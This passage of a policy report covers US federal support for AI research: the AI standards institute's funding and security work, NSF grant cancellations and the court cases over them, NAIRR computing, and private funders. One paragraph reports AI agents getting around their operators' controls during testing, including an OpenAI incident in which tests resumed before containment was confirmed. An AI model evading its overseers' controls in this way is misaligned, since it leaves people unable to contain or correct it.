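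Funding is a tighter limit. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the institute's operating budget at $15 million and considers it far too small. That is more than Mint's figure but less than a fifth of the British institute's budget. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) argued that NIST's expertise in measurement made it well suited to lead federal work on AI. Support for a larger institute therefore comes from within the administration's own party, but so far the institute has been small, with a long list of duties.

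Most of the institute's recent work concerns models and their security. It has assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With two federal security agencies, it has published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. They include confirming that agents are contained before work resumes, and notifying the government. In July, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether agents were contained, and tests resumed too early. The practices do not require anyone to report incidents, so they give outside researchers no new data.

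Two strands come closer to sociotechnical research. The first is a March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the rest of the government. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the institute will help GSA with "hands-on testing within real federal workflows". Because the government is deploying the tools itself, it does not need consent from an employer or a hospital, and it could learn how its own staff use a tool as well as how the model performs. A separate GSA draft for AI contracts would also allow tests for bias and truthfulness. GSA did not answer FedScoop's question about whether it would publish the assessments. If it keeps them private, they may help agencies buy better software without adding to what researchers know.

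The second strand is guidance on method. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to a draft from early 2026, automated benchmarks work less well for subjective questions and for tasks that involve people. In November the institute asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, for example in planning a cyberattack. Researchers can measure it with the same kind of controlled experiment that the British institute used to study persuasion. The institute's national security work could therefore improve methods that social researchers also need, even though the harms are different.

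Outsiders have trouble finding out how federal testing works. In September 2026, after a lawsuit under freedom of information law, the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. The administration then withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The good reasons for keeping the details of a weapons test secret apply less obviously to the terms on which companies and the government cooperate.

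### The National Science Foundation's cancelled grants

On 18 April 2025, the NSF began cancelling grants, telling universities that the projects no longer served its priorities. By that summer it had cancelled more than 1,500 grants originally worth over $1 billion. Counts differ because some grants were later reinstated, and the original value overstates the loss because researchers had already spent part of the money.

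The agency gave two main reasons. It said its efforts to widen participation in science must not favour some groups over others, which affected many projects on diversity and on science education. It also said it would no longer fund research to combat "misinformation" or "disinformation" that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. The second reason followed an executive order that Trump signed on his first day back in office, in which he accused the previous government of censorship by pressuring social media companies.

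The argument about speech has some basis. Federal officials had urged platforms to remove posts during the pandemic, and Republicans in Congress had objected that the NSF was paying for tools that could help moderators do so. A government may also decide that it has better uses for its research budget. But a study of why people believe false claims does not itself remove posts, and its results could equally help opponents of moderation show that it fails. The NSF was also ending projects already under way. A team that loses its funding halfway through a two-year survey cannot collect the missing months of data later, so the public may get nothing for the money already spent.

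Researchers and states went to court, with mixed results:

- In June 2025 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ordered three agencies, including the NSF, to restore grants to University of California researchers whom they had dismissed with form letters or because of the rules on diversity.
- In late July the NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, worth $108 million. Lin ruled on 12 August that this broke her order, and the NSF restored them.
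- On 1 August a judge in New York, John Cronan, refused to block the cancellations for 16 states that had sued. He thought that claims about ended grants probably belonged in a different court, which handles disputes over government contracts.
- On 21 August the Supreme Court took a similar view of which court should hear such claims, in a case about health research grants.

Whether researchers got their grants back therefore depended partly on where they worked. A team in California might recover its funding while a team in New York that had lost money for the same kind of study did not.

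The number of projects on AI and society that stopped is much harder to establish. The totals are a poor guide because science education made up the largest share of the cancelled money, and most of those projects had nothing to do with AI safety. Research on misinformation overlaps with AI safety where it deals with recommender systems, synthetic media or chatbots, but many studies of false beliefs involve no AI. Grant Witness, a public database run by volunteers, lists cancelled grants by title. A researcher could use it to count the relevant ones, though a title such as "online trust" would not show whether a project was relevant. Until someone makes that count carefully, the safest conclusion is that the NSF named one subject of direct interest to sociotechnical researchers and cancelled work on it, but that nobody has measured the scale well.

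The cancellations are also separate from the dispute over the NSF's total budget. The White House proposed cutting that budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. Most of the money remained, but researchers working on some subjects could no longer expect to get it. Some will have changed their topics before applying, an effect that lists of cancelled grants don't show.

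### Computing and the new priorities

Federal support for other AI research continued or grew. The NSF and its partners had started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024 to give academics computing power, data and models that they could not afford. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of technology to the pilot, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot's first call for projects was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

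The new government kept the scheme. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a lasting way to run it, and the NSF then looked for an organisation to operate a permanent centre. A newer regional scheme, a shared computing consortium for the Southeast, has similar aims. The White House announced it in October 2026, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026).

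The action plan contains more for safety researchers than its tone might suggest. It recommends:

- a programme on interpretability, on controlling AI systems and on making them robust, led by the defence research agency DARPA;
- federal investment in testbeds, where researchers can try AI systems in realistic settings, and regular meetings at which agencies and researchers share evaluation methods;
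- research on how AI affects jobs, through a new hub at the Department of Labor;
- a revision of NIST's guide to AI risk, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The labour research would be sociotechnical by any definition, since the effect of AI on jobs depends on how employers use it. The last item works against the others. For example, a team could in principle use a federal testbed to check a chatbot for false political claims, but the guide that federal agencies follow would no longer include such claims among the problems to look for.

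Most of the large new programmes treat AI as a tool for other sciences. The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. A NIST programme from July 2026 tests models on hidden data, so that developers can't train on the answers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside experts can submit their own datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. A social scientist could in theory propose a dataset on, say, advice to people in debt, but the programme doesn't study the people who follow the advice.

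In October 2026 Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes a list of the groups the force will deal with, which includes consumers, religious organisations and AI companies but not universities.

### Who gained, who lost and what private money replaced

Researchers who study dangerous capabilities, security or the inner workings of models have kept their federal support and gained more. The institute that tests models now has agreements with more developers than in 2024, and interpretability and control are priorities in the action plan. Academics in any field who mainly need computing power are also better placed, as long as NAIRR continues.

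The clearest losses are in research on misinformation and discrimination, from which the government withdrew money, partners or official encouragement, and sometimes all three. No federal rule discourages research on chatbots and mental health, and politicians in both parties worry about children who use companion chatbots. But none of the new programmes is designed for this research, and computing credits do not cover its main costs, which are participants and staff.

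Private funders have replaced part of the loss. In 2025 the Spencer Foundation and others offered up to $25,000 each to researchers who had lost NSF grants for work on education. That is enough to finish an analysis or keep a student for a few months. That October, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, an initiative covering democracy, work, education and security. The average of $100 million a year is large for this field, but much of it may go to advocacy and practical projects instead of research.

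AI companies have also offered money. In late 2025 OpenAI announced up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. That could pay for several trials the size of the one it ran with MIT, but many applicants would be studying OpenAI's own product, which may discourage them from asking awkward questions. Foundations have their own preferences too. The NSF was especially valuable because researchers could propose subjects no company or donor cared about and have other scientists judge them. Neither foundations nor companies offer that on a comparable scale.
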